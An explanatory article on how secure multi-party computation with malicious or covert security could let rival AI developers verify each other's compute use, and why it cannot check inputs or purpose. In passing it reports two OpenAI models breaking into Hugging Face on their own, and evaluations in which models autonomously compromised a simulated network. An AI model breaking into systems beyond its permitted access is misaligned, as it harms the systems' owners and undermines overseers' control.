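# Malicious security in joint AI training: what it can prove about compute use, and why it cannot prove purpose

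## What would competing AI developers need to check about each other's computing?

Malicious security is a cryptographic guarantee for parties who want to compute something together but do not trust one another. Roughly, it means that a party who breaks the rules of the computation cannot change the result without the others noticing. "Malicious" refers to the cheater the protocol must withstand. Cryptographers have worked on such guarantees since the 1980s, often using sealed-bid auctions and elections as examples.

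AI verification, a much younger field, studies how a company or government could check a rival's claims about the AI systems it builds, when the rival may be lying and, even if honest, won't hand over its models and data for inspection. If competing developers ran some of their training, or at least some of their bookkeeping, inside a protocol with malicious security, perhaps none of them could cheat on an agreement about how much computing goes into AI. How much this would help depends on what they need to check.

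### Training runs and how to count them

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. A program feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (called parameters, or weights) to reduce that error, and repeats these steps for weeks or months. Developers do this on AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs, that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Thousands of these chips wired together form a cluster.

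The simplest unit of computing is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use it in their scheme for audited compute disclosures, where each company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours. But an hour on a new chip buys more computing than an hour on an old one, so rules about training usually count FLOP instead. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. There are two common ways to estimate the FLOP in a run:

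- from the chips: number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run really achieves;
- from the model: about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training data.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. Compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly the same amount. An outsider who knows both figures can compare them, and a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. However, the estimate from chip-hours depends on the developer reporting utilisation accurately. If it reports 40% but really gets 50%, it has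 done a quarter more computing in those 7 million chip-hours than it disclosed.

### Why a developer would want to check

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also called for a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that any of these companies could in theory slow down tomorrow, but because they compete with one another, their proposals depend on the others joining in.

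States face the same problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, that a state that restrains itself alone may weaken its AI industry and still face the same dangers from everyone else's systems.

In a toy model, a developer gains *a* if both sides hold back, loses *c* if it holds back alone, gains *g* if it races while its rival holds back, and gets nothing if both race. Let *p* be its probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice when *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *pg*, or *p* > *c*/(*a* − *g* + *c*) as long as *a* is larger than *g*. With *a* = 4, *g* = 1 and *c* = 6, the developer has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, and verification might give it that confidence. If *g* is at least as large as *a*, no amount of confidence is enough, because the developer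 does at least as well by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Checking then helps only if getting caught carries a penalty, and Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate problem.

### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it is following the rules, and the verifier checks whether it is. In their setting, the prover is a company or a government, and the verifier is a government body or a third party. Competing developers would presumably each play both roles.

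Checking starts from declarations. A training-run declaration is a developer's statement of what model it trained, with what data, what code and how much compute. Baker and colleagues would have it include the weights themselves, along with extra material such as intermediate results and figures on hardware utilisation. Since this is the most valuable property an AI company has, they want the reporting and the checking to happen through technology that keeps it confidential. The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are correct and that they are complete, and Baker and colleagues split this into four subgoals:

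- **1.A: Declared uses are accurate.** The developer really did the training it claims, and the declared model really came out of it. The same goes for declared inference (running a finished model for users) and for non-AI work on the same chips.
- **1.B: Declared uses have the required properties.** A declaration can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who openly declares training data that contain prohibited biological sequences.
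- **2.A: Known clusters hide no other large use.** The declared workloads have to account for what the declared chips did.
- **2.B: No hidden clusters exist.** This covers secret data centres, undeclared clusters inside known data centres, and large scattered collections of chips under one owner.

If all four hold, nobody can have made a large non-compliant use of AI chips. "Large" means the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The framework does not cover smaller uses. It covers a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but may not cover a rule about all of the data, because a developer could break that rule with very little computing.

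Counting chip-hours is useful for Subgoal 2.A. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre would argue that it had too few unconfirmed chip-hours left for a violation. It would keep a register of what its chips did and let the verifier check it, partly by re-running declared workloads in a facility that both sides trust. For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the verifier has confirmed 38 million of them, the remaining 5.2 million are too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it has confirmed only 35 million, the remaining 8.2 million are enough. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers can spread a run over many sites of, for example, 5,000 chips each, so a verifier can't ignore smaller data centres.

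A cheater only has to beat one subgoal. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a violation of 1.A, 1.B or 2.A but a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster (2.B), a sensible cheater builds the hidden cluster, and the whole regime has about a 20% chance of catching them. Excellent cryptography for 1.A therefore helps little if 2.B stays weak. Baker and colleagues note that several small violations under different subgoals could add up to a large one, which this weakest-link rule ignores. Their candidate methods for checking are security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research has advanced considerably.

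### What developers report today

Current rules are far from this. The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act. Under the 2024 text, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, and its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The EU amended the Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the main reasons were missing technical standards and slow national set-up.

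The developer calculates its own FLOP total and sends the notice. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reads the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have checked the systemic-risk criteria for themselves.

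Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). But evaluating a model serves subgoal 1.B. It shows what the model can do, and little about how many chip-hours went into it or what else the developer's chips were doing that month. The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool, which may be its most useful means of finding undeclared training runs.

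In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter from three civil-society groups, also signed by researchers such as Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use. An example had come that summer, when two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

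The American arrangement is looser. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. In early December they agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls and a meeting of an independent board committee should follow by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the dated commitments mentions compute totals or training-run declarations, and none lets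 a rival see what the auditor finds.

### The cryptographic tools

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols by which several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, used 340 million and 275 million chip-hours last quarter and want to know the total. They could both give their figures to an accountant they trust, or they could use an MPC protocol, which replaces the accountant with messages between them. MPC does not hide what can be worked out from the output, so Alder could subtract its own 340 million from the total to get Birch's figure. They would reveal less by computing a yes-or-no answer, such as whether their total exceeds 600 million. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, has a similar aim, but the parties send encrypted data to one approved program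 and trust the hardware to run it faithfully. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

Secret sharing is the usual way to build such a protocol. Each party splits its number into random-looking pieces that are meaningless alone but add up to the number. In this example, all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock wraps around at 12. Alder picks a random number, 812, sends it to Birch and keeps 528, since 812 + 528 = 1,340, which wraps to its number, 340. Birch picks 109, sends it to Alder and keeps 166. Alder then adds the pieces it holds, 528 + 109 = 637, and Birch adds 812 + 166 = 978. They announce these two sums, which add up to 1,615 and wrap to 615, the right total in millions. Multiplication requires further messages. If *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, then *xy* contains the terms *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and neither party holds both factors of either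 term. With addition and multiplication they can compute anything a computer can, including a comparison with 600 or a step of model training.

Birch could cheat by waiting for Alder's 637, working out the true total, and announcing 878 instead of 978, so that Alder arrives at 515. Malicious security protects against this kind of cheating. But it doesn't stop Birch from starting with 175 instead of 275, which would make the total just as wrong even if every later step were correct.

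A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Alder can join its figure, 340, to a long random string, run both through a hash function (a public scrambling function that nobody can practically reverse) and publish the result. Alder can later reveal the figure and the string, and anybody can recompute the hash to check them. Without the random string, Birch could hash every number up to 1,000 and see which one matched. Other commitment schemes allow arithmetic on the committed figures. In one, the commitment to *a* is *g*^*a* · *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and *r* is random. Multiplying Alder's commitment by Birch's gives a commitment to the sum of their figures. A commitment stops Alder from changing its number afterwards, but it doesn't show that the number was true.

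A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Alder could use one to prove that its committed figure, 340, is below 512 without disclosing the figure. It writes the figure as nine binary digits and publishes a separate commitment to each. It then proves that each commitment contains a 0 or a 1 by answering random challenges, which it would have only a negligible chance of answering correctly if any commitment contained something else. The verifier combines the nine commitments, weighted by 256, 128 and so on down to 1, and checks that they match the commitment to the whole figure. Nine binary digits can't express a number above 511, so the committed figure must be below 512. In principle, the same approach can prove claims about much longer computations, even that certain code and data produced a certain model.

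### Three ways to use them

Developers could use these tools in three quite different arrangements. Matching these arrangements to the four subgoals is an inference from the definitions, not a proposal by Baker and colleagues.

In joint training, Alder and Birch secret-share their data and train one model together, running every step on the shares. Neither needs a declaration from the other about this run, because both took part in it. The protocol therefore meets subgoal 1.A for that run, but it gives Alder no information about the rest of Birch's chips.

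They could also train separately and use MPC only to compute a joint statistic, such as their total chip-hours or whether anyone went over a cap. This needs far less computing because the inputs are a handful of numbers rather than a training set. The main benefit is confidentiality. Alder never sees Birch's figure, so Birch may be more willing to enter it. But the figure comes from Birch's own records, and the protocol doesn't check whether those records are accurate (1.A) or cover everything Birch's chips did (2.A and 2.B).

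The remaining option is for one developer to prove a claim about its own run to the others. Alder commits to its data, its code and a series of snapshots of the model, then proves that the snapshots follow from one another as declared. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, or let a verifier re-run parts of the training in a facility they both trust, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. This directly addresses 1.A, and also part of 1.B if Alder proves the result of a test on the finished model. Birch doesn't have to contribute any data or computing, but it still has to find out by other means whether Alder trained a second, undeclared model.

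## What exactly does malicious security promise?

The rough description, that nobody can break the rules and change the result unnoticed, doesn't specify which rules matter or what counts as a change. Cryptographers define security by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one in which the parties hand their data to a trusted party that does the whole computation for them. A protocol is secure if running it is "just as good" as using the trusted party, as *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* puts it. Cryptographers use this comparison rather than a list of forbidden attacks because an attacker would look for an attack that isn't on the list.

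### The real run and the ideal run

Suppose *n* developers with datasets D₁, ..., Dₙ want to train one model together. They first agree on a function *f* that fully specifies the training: the model's structure, the algorithm, the number of steps, and how to draw the random starting weights. The output f(D₁, ..., Dₙ) is the finished model. Cryptographers call an imaginary trusted party that computes *f* the ideal functionality.

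*Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) is a small working example. It lets a few competing organisations, such as banks that want to detect money laundering, train simple linear models on their combined data. The ideal functionality in its security theorem is one particular training algorithm, which Helen runs for a fixed number of rounds.

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, write out the standard definition in full. A single adversary controls all the corrupted parties, so cheaters can coordinate perfectly. Applied to joint training, the ideal run goes like this:

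1. Every developer holds its dataset. The adversary may have some outside information as well.
2. Each honest developer gives its dataset to the trusted party. For each corrupted developer, the adversary hands over the true dataset, a different one of the same size, or a refusal. After a refusal, the trusted party tells everyone who refused, and the run ends.
3. The trusted party computes *f* on the datasets it received and gives the corrupted developers their outputs.
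4. The adversary decides whether the run continues. If it does, the honest developers get their outputs too. If not, they only learn which corrupted developer stopped the run.
5. The honest developers report what the trusted party sent them. The adversary reports anything it can compute from what it has seen.

In the real run there is no trusted party. The honest developers follow the protocol, and the adversary sends whatever messages it likes on behalf of the corrupted ones. The protocol, π, is secure if for every efficient adversary *A* in the real run there is an efficient adversary *S* in the ideal run, called the simulator, such that for all inputs

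IDEAL(*f*, *S*) ≈ REAL(π, *A*).

Each side represents the honest developers' outputs and the adversary's report. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the length of the cryptographic keys. So whatever the adversary achieves in the real run, it could also have achieved if a trusted party had run the computation.

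Correctness follows from comparing the honest developers' outputs in the real and ideal runs. In the ideal run, Alder receives either the model that *f* produces from Alder's true data and whatever Birch submitted, or a notice that the run has stopped. If Birch could make Alder accept any other model in the real run, the two runs would differ and the protocol would fail the definition.

Privacy follows from the adversary's half, as the earlier sum of chip-hours shows. Alder entered 340 and Birch 275, and during the protocol Alder received two numbers from Birch, 109 and 978. A simulator given only Alder's side and the total, 615, can invent such a pair. It picks a random number, say 431, in place of 109. Adding the 528 that Alder kept gives 959, so Birch's announcement has to be 656, because 959 + 656 = 1,615, which wraps to 615. Invented pairs have exactly the same distribution as real ones,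 so Alder can learn only what it could have worked out from the total without Birch's messages.

The remaining property, independence of inputs, comes from step 2, where the adversary hands over its data before it has seen anything derived from anyone else's. The sum protocol lacks this property. If Birch always announced 100 less than it should, this wouldn't count as an attack under the definition, since Birch could do the same with a trusted party by entering 175. But Birch can also wait for Alder's 637 and then announce 962, which makes the total exactly 599, just under a cap of 600. To get that result from a trusted party, Birch would have to enter 259 without knowing Alder's 340. No simulator can do this reliably, so the protocol is not maliciously secure, although it works well for parties who follow the rules.

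### What a trusted party would let a cheater do

The definition permits everything that the adversary can do in the ideal run. Most importantly, a corrupted developer picks its own input. Zheng and colleagues say openly that Helen does not prevent a party from choosing a bad dataset, and no protocol could do so through this definition alone, since the trusted party has no way of knowing what Birch's "real" data are. (What Birch can do with this freedom is a large subject of its own.)

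A corrupted developer may also refuse to take part, or stop the run after seeing its output, which it keeps and can study indefinitely. If *f* gives everyone the finished weights, anything Alder can extract from them about Birch's data is a legitimate part of the result. The parties also learn how much data each put in, because the definition assumes that everyone knows the length of the inputs. Aumann and Lindell note that some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. A developer that wants to keep the size of its dataset secret would have to pad the dataset.

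### Passive, covert and malicious adversaries

A passive adversary follows the protocol and only studies the messages it sees. Aumann and Lindell consider this model suitable for parties who essentially trust each other but worry about leaks. It describes competitors poorly. The banks behind Helen's money-laundering example told Zheng and colleagues that they were not comfortable relying on their rivals' good behaviour when sensitive data were at stake. A malicious adversary, at the other extreme, may do anything, including things that hurt itself.

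Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary as a middle case, a party that is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. They had in mind companies and governments that "cannot afford the embarrassment, loss of reputation, and negative press". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses this adversary as its threat model for checking AI computations under an agreement between rival nations.

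The protection against such a party depends on a number that Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy lets the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. The requirement scales with *p* because a party may cheat only rarely. A party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught in the other ninety-nine, so a definition that required the honest parties to catch every cheater with probability at least ε couldn't work.

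Aumann and Lindell make this precise in three ways. The weakest version is flawed because a cheater's decision may depend on the other side's data, so that it takes the risk only when the data are worth stealing. In the other two versions, a corrupted developer in the ideal run can send the trusted party the instruction "cheat" instead of a dataset. In the middle version, the trusted party then gives the cheater everyone else's data and exposes the cheater with probability ε. If the cheater escapes exposure, it can also dictate what the honest developers receive. In the strongest version, the cheater gets the data only if it escapes exposure.

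For AI developers the difference between these two matters a great deal, because the data may be the main prize. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the penalty for a cheater that the others catch, and *K* the value of whatever it keeps even then. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − ε)*G* + ε(*K* − *L*),

and cheating doesn't pay if *L* > *K* + *G*(1 − ε)/ε. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth $1 billion. In the strongest version *K* is zero, so with ε = 1/2 the penalty has to exceed $1 billion, while with ε = 9/10 about $111 million is enough. In the middle version, if the stolen data alone are worth $600 million, the penalty at ε = 9/10 has to exceed $711 million.

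Protocol designers can choose ε. In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, one side prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one for inspection. Three copies, with each bit of input split into three pieces, give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 9/10. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith's *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation Against Covert Adversaries* extended the approach to larger groups. With full malicious security, an attempt to cheat fails except with negligible probability, and the cheater learns nothing from it.

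The calculation has two limits. First, the definition does not count a false input as cheating, so a developer that enters a false chip-hour count faces no risk of detection from the protocol, however high ε is. Second, the guarantee is about detection, which deters only a party that cares about the penalty. A developer that believes one stolen dataset will decide the race may set *G* so high that no realistic *L* outweighs it.

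### How many cheaters a protocol can tolerate

When a protocol detects a cheat, it still has to do something about it. Cryptographers distinguish several grades of outcome:

| Grade | What the honest developers can rely on |
|---|---|
| Security with abort | They get a correct result or learn that the run has failed. |
| Identifiable abort | If the run fails, they also agree on who is to blame. |
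| Fairness | The cheaters get the result only if the honest developers get it too. |
| Guaranteed output delivery | They get a correct result whatever the cheaters do. |

Guaranteed output delivery implies fairness, but identifiable abort does not. It only puts a name to the developer that ran off with the result.

Which grade is possible depends on *t*, the number of corrupted parties. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* showed that a group can compute any function as long as fewer than half of its members are malicious. Earlier protocols had needed fewer than a third. Beaver's protocol assumes a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message from a sender.

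Six developers could then tolerate two cheaters, but they would have to be confident that no three of them were colluding. That is a lot to assume of companies that want to verify each other because they don't trust each other. Helen doesn't need that assumption, because it protects each organisation even if all the others conspire against it. But protocols that tolerate a corrupted majority usually offer a lower grade of security. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) points out that SPDZ, the widely used protocol on which Helen builds, gives only security with abort. If a SPDZ check fails in a run among six banks, the five honest ones know that somebody cheated but may not know who.

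Wang and colleagues add a third party so that the computation can continue after someone cheats. The third party follows the rules but may try to learn the secret inputs. When one participant accuses another, the third party checks the accusation against the accused's commitments. If the accusation holds up, the third party releases a key that lets the others recover the cheater's shares and continue. This works for up to *n* − 2 cheaters among *n* participants. With *n* − 1, the protocol has to stop, because the last honest participant would end up with everyone's shares and could read all the secret inputs.

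The numbers of cheaters that groups of different sizes can tolerate are therefore:

| Outcome and setting | Condition | 2 developers | 3 developers | 6 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed output, private channels only | *t* < *n*/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guaranteed output, with broadcast | *t* < *n*/2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Guaranteed output, with a rule-following third party | *t* ≤ *n* − 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
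| Security with abort | *t* ≤ *n* − 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

### Why two rivals can't have fairness in general

For two developers on their own, no cleverer protocol will turn the zeros into ones. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this with about the simplest joint computation there is, a coin toss. Two parties exchange messages over *r* rounds and each outputs a bit. When both are honest, the bits match with probability at least 1/2 + δ. Then there is always an efficient way for one of them to cheat that biases the other's bit by at least

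δ/(4*r* + 1),

where the bias is the distance between the probability of a 0 and 1/2.

The proof is based on what happens if one party stops sending messages. At every point in the protocol, each party has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other party stopped. The two fallback bits are independent before the first message and usually match by the end, so some message must make them more likely to match. The party about to send that message can work out its own fallback bit first. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends the message, which makes the other party's fallback bit more likely to match, and then stops. Otherwise it stops immediately, leaving the other party with its older fallback bit. Cleve lists 4*r* + 1 quitting strategies, including never taking part at all, and shows that their average bias reaches the bound, so at least one of them must reach it too.

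With 100 rounds and perfect agreement (δ = 1/2), the minimum bias is about an eighth of a percentage point. The definition requires any difference from the ideal run to be negligible, and a quantity that shrinks only in proportion to 1/*r* isn't. The same argument covers larger groups in which half the members are corrupted, since each half can be treated as one party. According to Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, the best protocols for more than two decades had a bias proportional to 1/√*r*, far above this minimum.

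No general method can compute every function fairly between two parties, though particular functions may still have fair protocols. A general method would also produce fair coin tosses, which are impossible. This is why Aumann and Lindell's ideal run gives the adversary its output first and then lets it stop the run before the other party receives its own.

In joint training, stopping early can do much more damage than slightly biasing a coin flip. After weeks of shared work, Birch could receive the finished model and leave Alder with only random-looking shares. Releasing snapshots of the model to both sides during the run could limit the loss, though this is an extrapolation from these results, not a published proposal. With daily snapshots, a developer that quit would be at most a day's training ahead. However, every snapshot is an additional output, and Birch could study the whole series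 for traces of Alder's data.

A joint compute count has a similar problem. Suppose the protocol computes whether Alder and Birch have together exceeded 600 million chip-hours. Birch sees the answer first, and if it is "yes", Birch disconnects and blames its network. Alder never receives the answer, though it may infer it from when Birch disconnected.

### Which grade an agreement with penalties needs

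A bare abort isn't enough, because if six developers learn only that a run has failed, they can't penalise anyone, and a cheater can wreck every run with impunity. They need at least identifiable abort, where they also learn who cheated. Aumann and Lindell require all honest parties to agree on the same culprit for this reason, and they also require that the protocol practically never names an honest party.

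When Alder and Birch train a model together and Alder detects cheating, Alder knows that Birch is responsible because Alder followed the protocol. A regulator or arbitrator sees only two companies accusing each other. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes the honest party's inability to prove the cheating as a drawback that keeps ordinary covert security out of many practical settings. Asharov and Orlandi had proposed a remedy in 2012, in which the honest party also obtains a proof of cheating that any outsider can check. The penalty *L* in the calculation above is only credible with something like this, since a developer that cheated could otherwise deny it.

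A missing message is harder to prove than a false one. If Birch signs its messages and one is wrong, Alder can show it to the arbitrator, but Alder has no signed record of a message that never came. Birch may say that it sent the message and that Alder is pretending not to have received it. The participants could post every message on a shared bulletin board, as Wang and colleagues assume, but a large training run would generate an enormous number of them.

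Aumann and Lindell allow a protocol to treat stopping halfway as cheating. They largely reject a machine crash as an excuse, because a party can save its input, its random numbers and all incoming messages to disk, restart, and continue where it left off. AI developers already save snapshots during training because hardware fails often in large clusters, so it seems reasonable to give a developer that stops a fixed time to resume before it must pay a penalty.

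With such a rule, the agreement doesn't need cryptographic fairness. If outsiders can always see who quit, ε is effectively 1 for quitting, and a developer gains nothing by quitting as long as the penalty is larger than the value of having the result alone. Guaranteed output delivery would be better, but two rivals can't have it in general, and larger groups would need either an honest majority or a third party they all trust to follow the rules.

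### Developers whose machines someone has broken into

Cryptographers count a party as corrupted if the adversary controls its machines, whatever its management intended. A developer can therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still count as the cheating party in the next training run if an attacker controls its machines.

Such break-ins are getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had relatively strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched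 off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An AI company's security staff would presumably notice more, but a protocol for rival developers should still allow for the possibility that one of them has an intruder.

An intruder can also eliminate the honest majority without any collusion between developers. For example, one attacker might get into three out of six developers through software that they all use. Aumann and Lindell's definition also fixes the set of corrupted parties before the run starts, but a training run lasts for weeks and an attacker might get in halfway through. Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* adapts the covert model to adversaries that choose which parties to corrupt during the run.

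Break-ins weaken deterrence most. The expected-gain calculation assumes that the cheater bears the loss *L*, but if an intruder cheats from inside Birch's machines, Birch bears it. An outsider that wants Alder's data loses nothing when the protocol exposes Birch, and one that wants the agreement to collapse might welcome the exposure. With ε = 9/10, such an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of stealing the data without facing the penalty if it is detected, so developers who take break-ins seriously have a good reason to accept the overhead of full malicious security.

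## How does a protocol catch tampering with a joint training run, and at what cost?

Whether developers can tolerate that overhead depends on the protocol. SPDZ (pronounced "speeds"), the protocol that Helen is built on, is the natural choice for competitors because it protects an honest developer even if everyone else in the group cheats. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) introduced it. The main idea is to attach a tag to every secret number, so that nobody can change the number without also forging the tag.

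### Tags under a key that nobody knows

SPDZ splits numbers into shares much the way Alder and Birch split their chip-hours, except that the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number. With a prime, the developers can divide by any number except 0, which the security argument relies on. Real systems use very large primes, but 101 is enough for an example.

Before training starts, the developers create a secret key, which is 17 here. Neither of them ever sees it during the run. Alder holds 60 and Birch holds 58, and their sum, 118, wraps to 17. The tag of a secret number is the number multiplied by the key. For the number 20 this is 17 × 20 = 340, which wraps to 37. Alder and Birch hold shares of the tag as well:

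| | Alder's share | Birch's share | Sum, wrapped at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 60 | 58 | 17 |
| Number | 50 | 71 | 20 |
| Tag | 90 | 48 | 37 |

Suppose the protocol now requires them to reveal the number, and Birch announces 74 instead of 71. Alder adds 50 and gets 23 instead of 20. But the tag of 23 would be 17 × 23 = 391, which wraps to 88, and their tag shares still add up to 37. To hide the change, Birch would have to add 17 × 3 = 51 to its tag share as well. Birch knows it added 3, but it doesn't know the key. The right correction would be 54 if the key were 18, and 19 if it were 40. All 101 possible keys are equally consistent with what Birch has seen, so it can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

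In general, if Birch adds *e* to a number and *d* to its tag, the check passes only if the key equals *d*/*e*. Only one of the *p* possible keys does, where *p* is a prime, so Birch's chance of passing is 1/*p*. With the 64-bit prime that Damgård and colleagues used, this is about 1 in 18 billion billion. A faster computer doesn't improve that chance, because Birch's shares contain no information about the key.

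There is a complication. Alder needs the key to check a tag, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues therefore postpone the check until the end of the computation. While it runs, the developers announce only their shares of the numbers, so for a while they may be working with wrong values. Before they reveal the result, they do the following:

1. They draw a random number *r* together and add up all the numbers revealed so far, multiplying the first by *r*, the second by *r*², and so on.
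2. Each developer adds up its tag shares with the same weights and commits to the sum. It also commits to its share of the result and of the result's tag.
3. They reveal the key.
4. They open their commitments to the tag sums. The tags should add up to the key times the weighted sum of the numbers.
5. If they do, the developers reveal the result and check its tag too. If they don't, everyone stops.

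Without the commitments, Birch could wait for the key and then correct its tag share, much as it waited for Alder's 637 in the chip-hour example. The random weights stop Birch from making several changes that cancel out. With *T* revealed numbers, the changes can cancel for at most *T* of the *p* possible values of *r*. With a 64-bit prime, the chance that they cancel is still below 1 in 18 billion after a billion revealed numbers. A large training run would involve far more numbers, so it would need a bigger prime or more frequent checks. Later versions of SPDZ can check tags without revealing the key, which makes frequent checks easier.

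### Multiplying secret numbers

Adding is easy because the tag of a sum is the sum of the tags. Each developer adds its own shares and sends nothing. Multiplying uses random triples that the developers create in the preparation phase. Each triple consists of secret numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *c* = *ab*, all shared and tagged.

Suppose Alder and Birch want to multiply two secret numbers, *x* = 20 and *y* = 4, and the next triple in the stock is 13, 2 and 26. They reveal the differences *x* − *a* = 7 and *y* − *b* = 2. These tell them nothing about *x* and *y*, because *a* and *b* are random and the developers use each triple only once. The product is then

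*xy* = *c* + 7*b* + 2*a* + 7 × 2 = 26 + 14 + 26 + 14 = 80.

Every term on the right is a secret number times a public one, except 7 × 2, which is public, so the developers can compute shares of 80, and of its tag, without further messages. Training a neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications like this one, along with comparisons, which developers can build from the other two operations.

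A cheater might try to spoil the triples themselves. To test one, the developers sacrifice another. They draw a random number *t* and use it to combine the two triples so that the result is always 0 if both are correct. If either is wrong, the result is 0 for at most one value of *t*, so a bad triple has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing.

The triples come from somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited amount of arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Roughly, each developer encrypts its own random numbers, and the developers add these up and multiply the sums while they are still encrypted. They then jointly decrypt the products so that each developer ends up with only a share. Zero-knowledge proofs stop a developer from submitting a malformed encryption. The joint decryption has no such protection, but a cheater there can at most add an error that the tags later expose.

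This preparation can happen before anyone has chosen the data or even the training program, but it takes most of the time. In a 2012 test by Damgård and colleagues, with three parties on a local network, preparing a multiplication took about 13 milliseconds and carrying it out took 0.05 milliseconds.

### What a cheater can do without the tags

Passively secure protocols leave the tags out, so Birch can add 3 to a number without anyone directly noticing. Birch may not be able to do anything useful with this, because it doesn't know what number it is changing. Random errors would presumably ruin the model, and the others would see that when they tested it. Companies also have reputations to lose. Researchers have used arguments like these to defend passive security for joint training.

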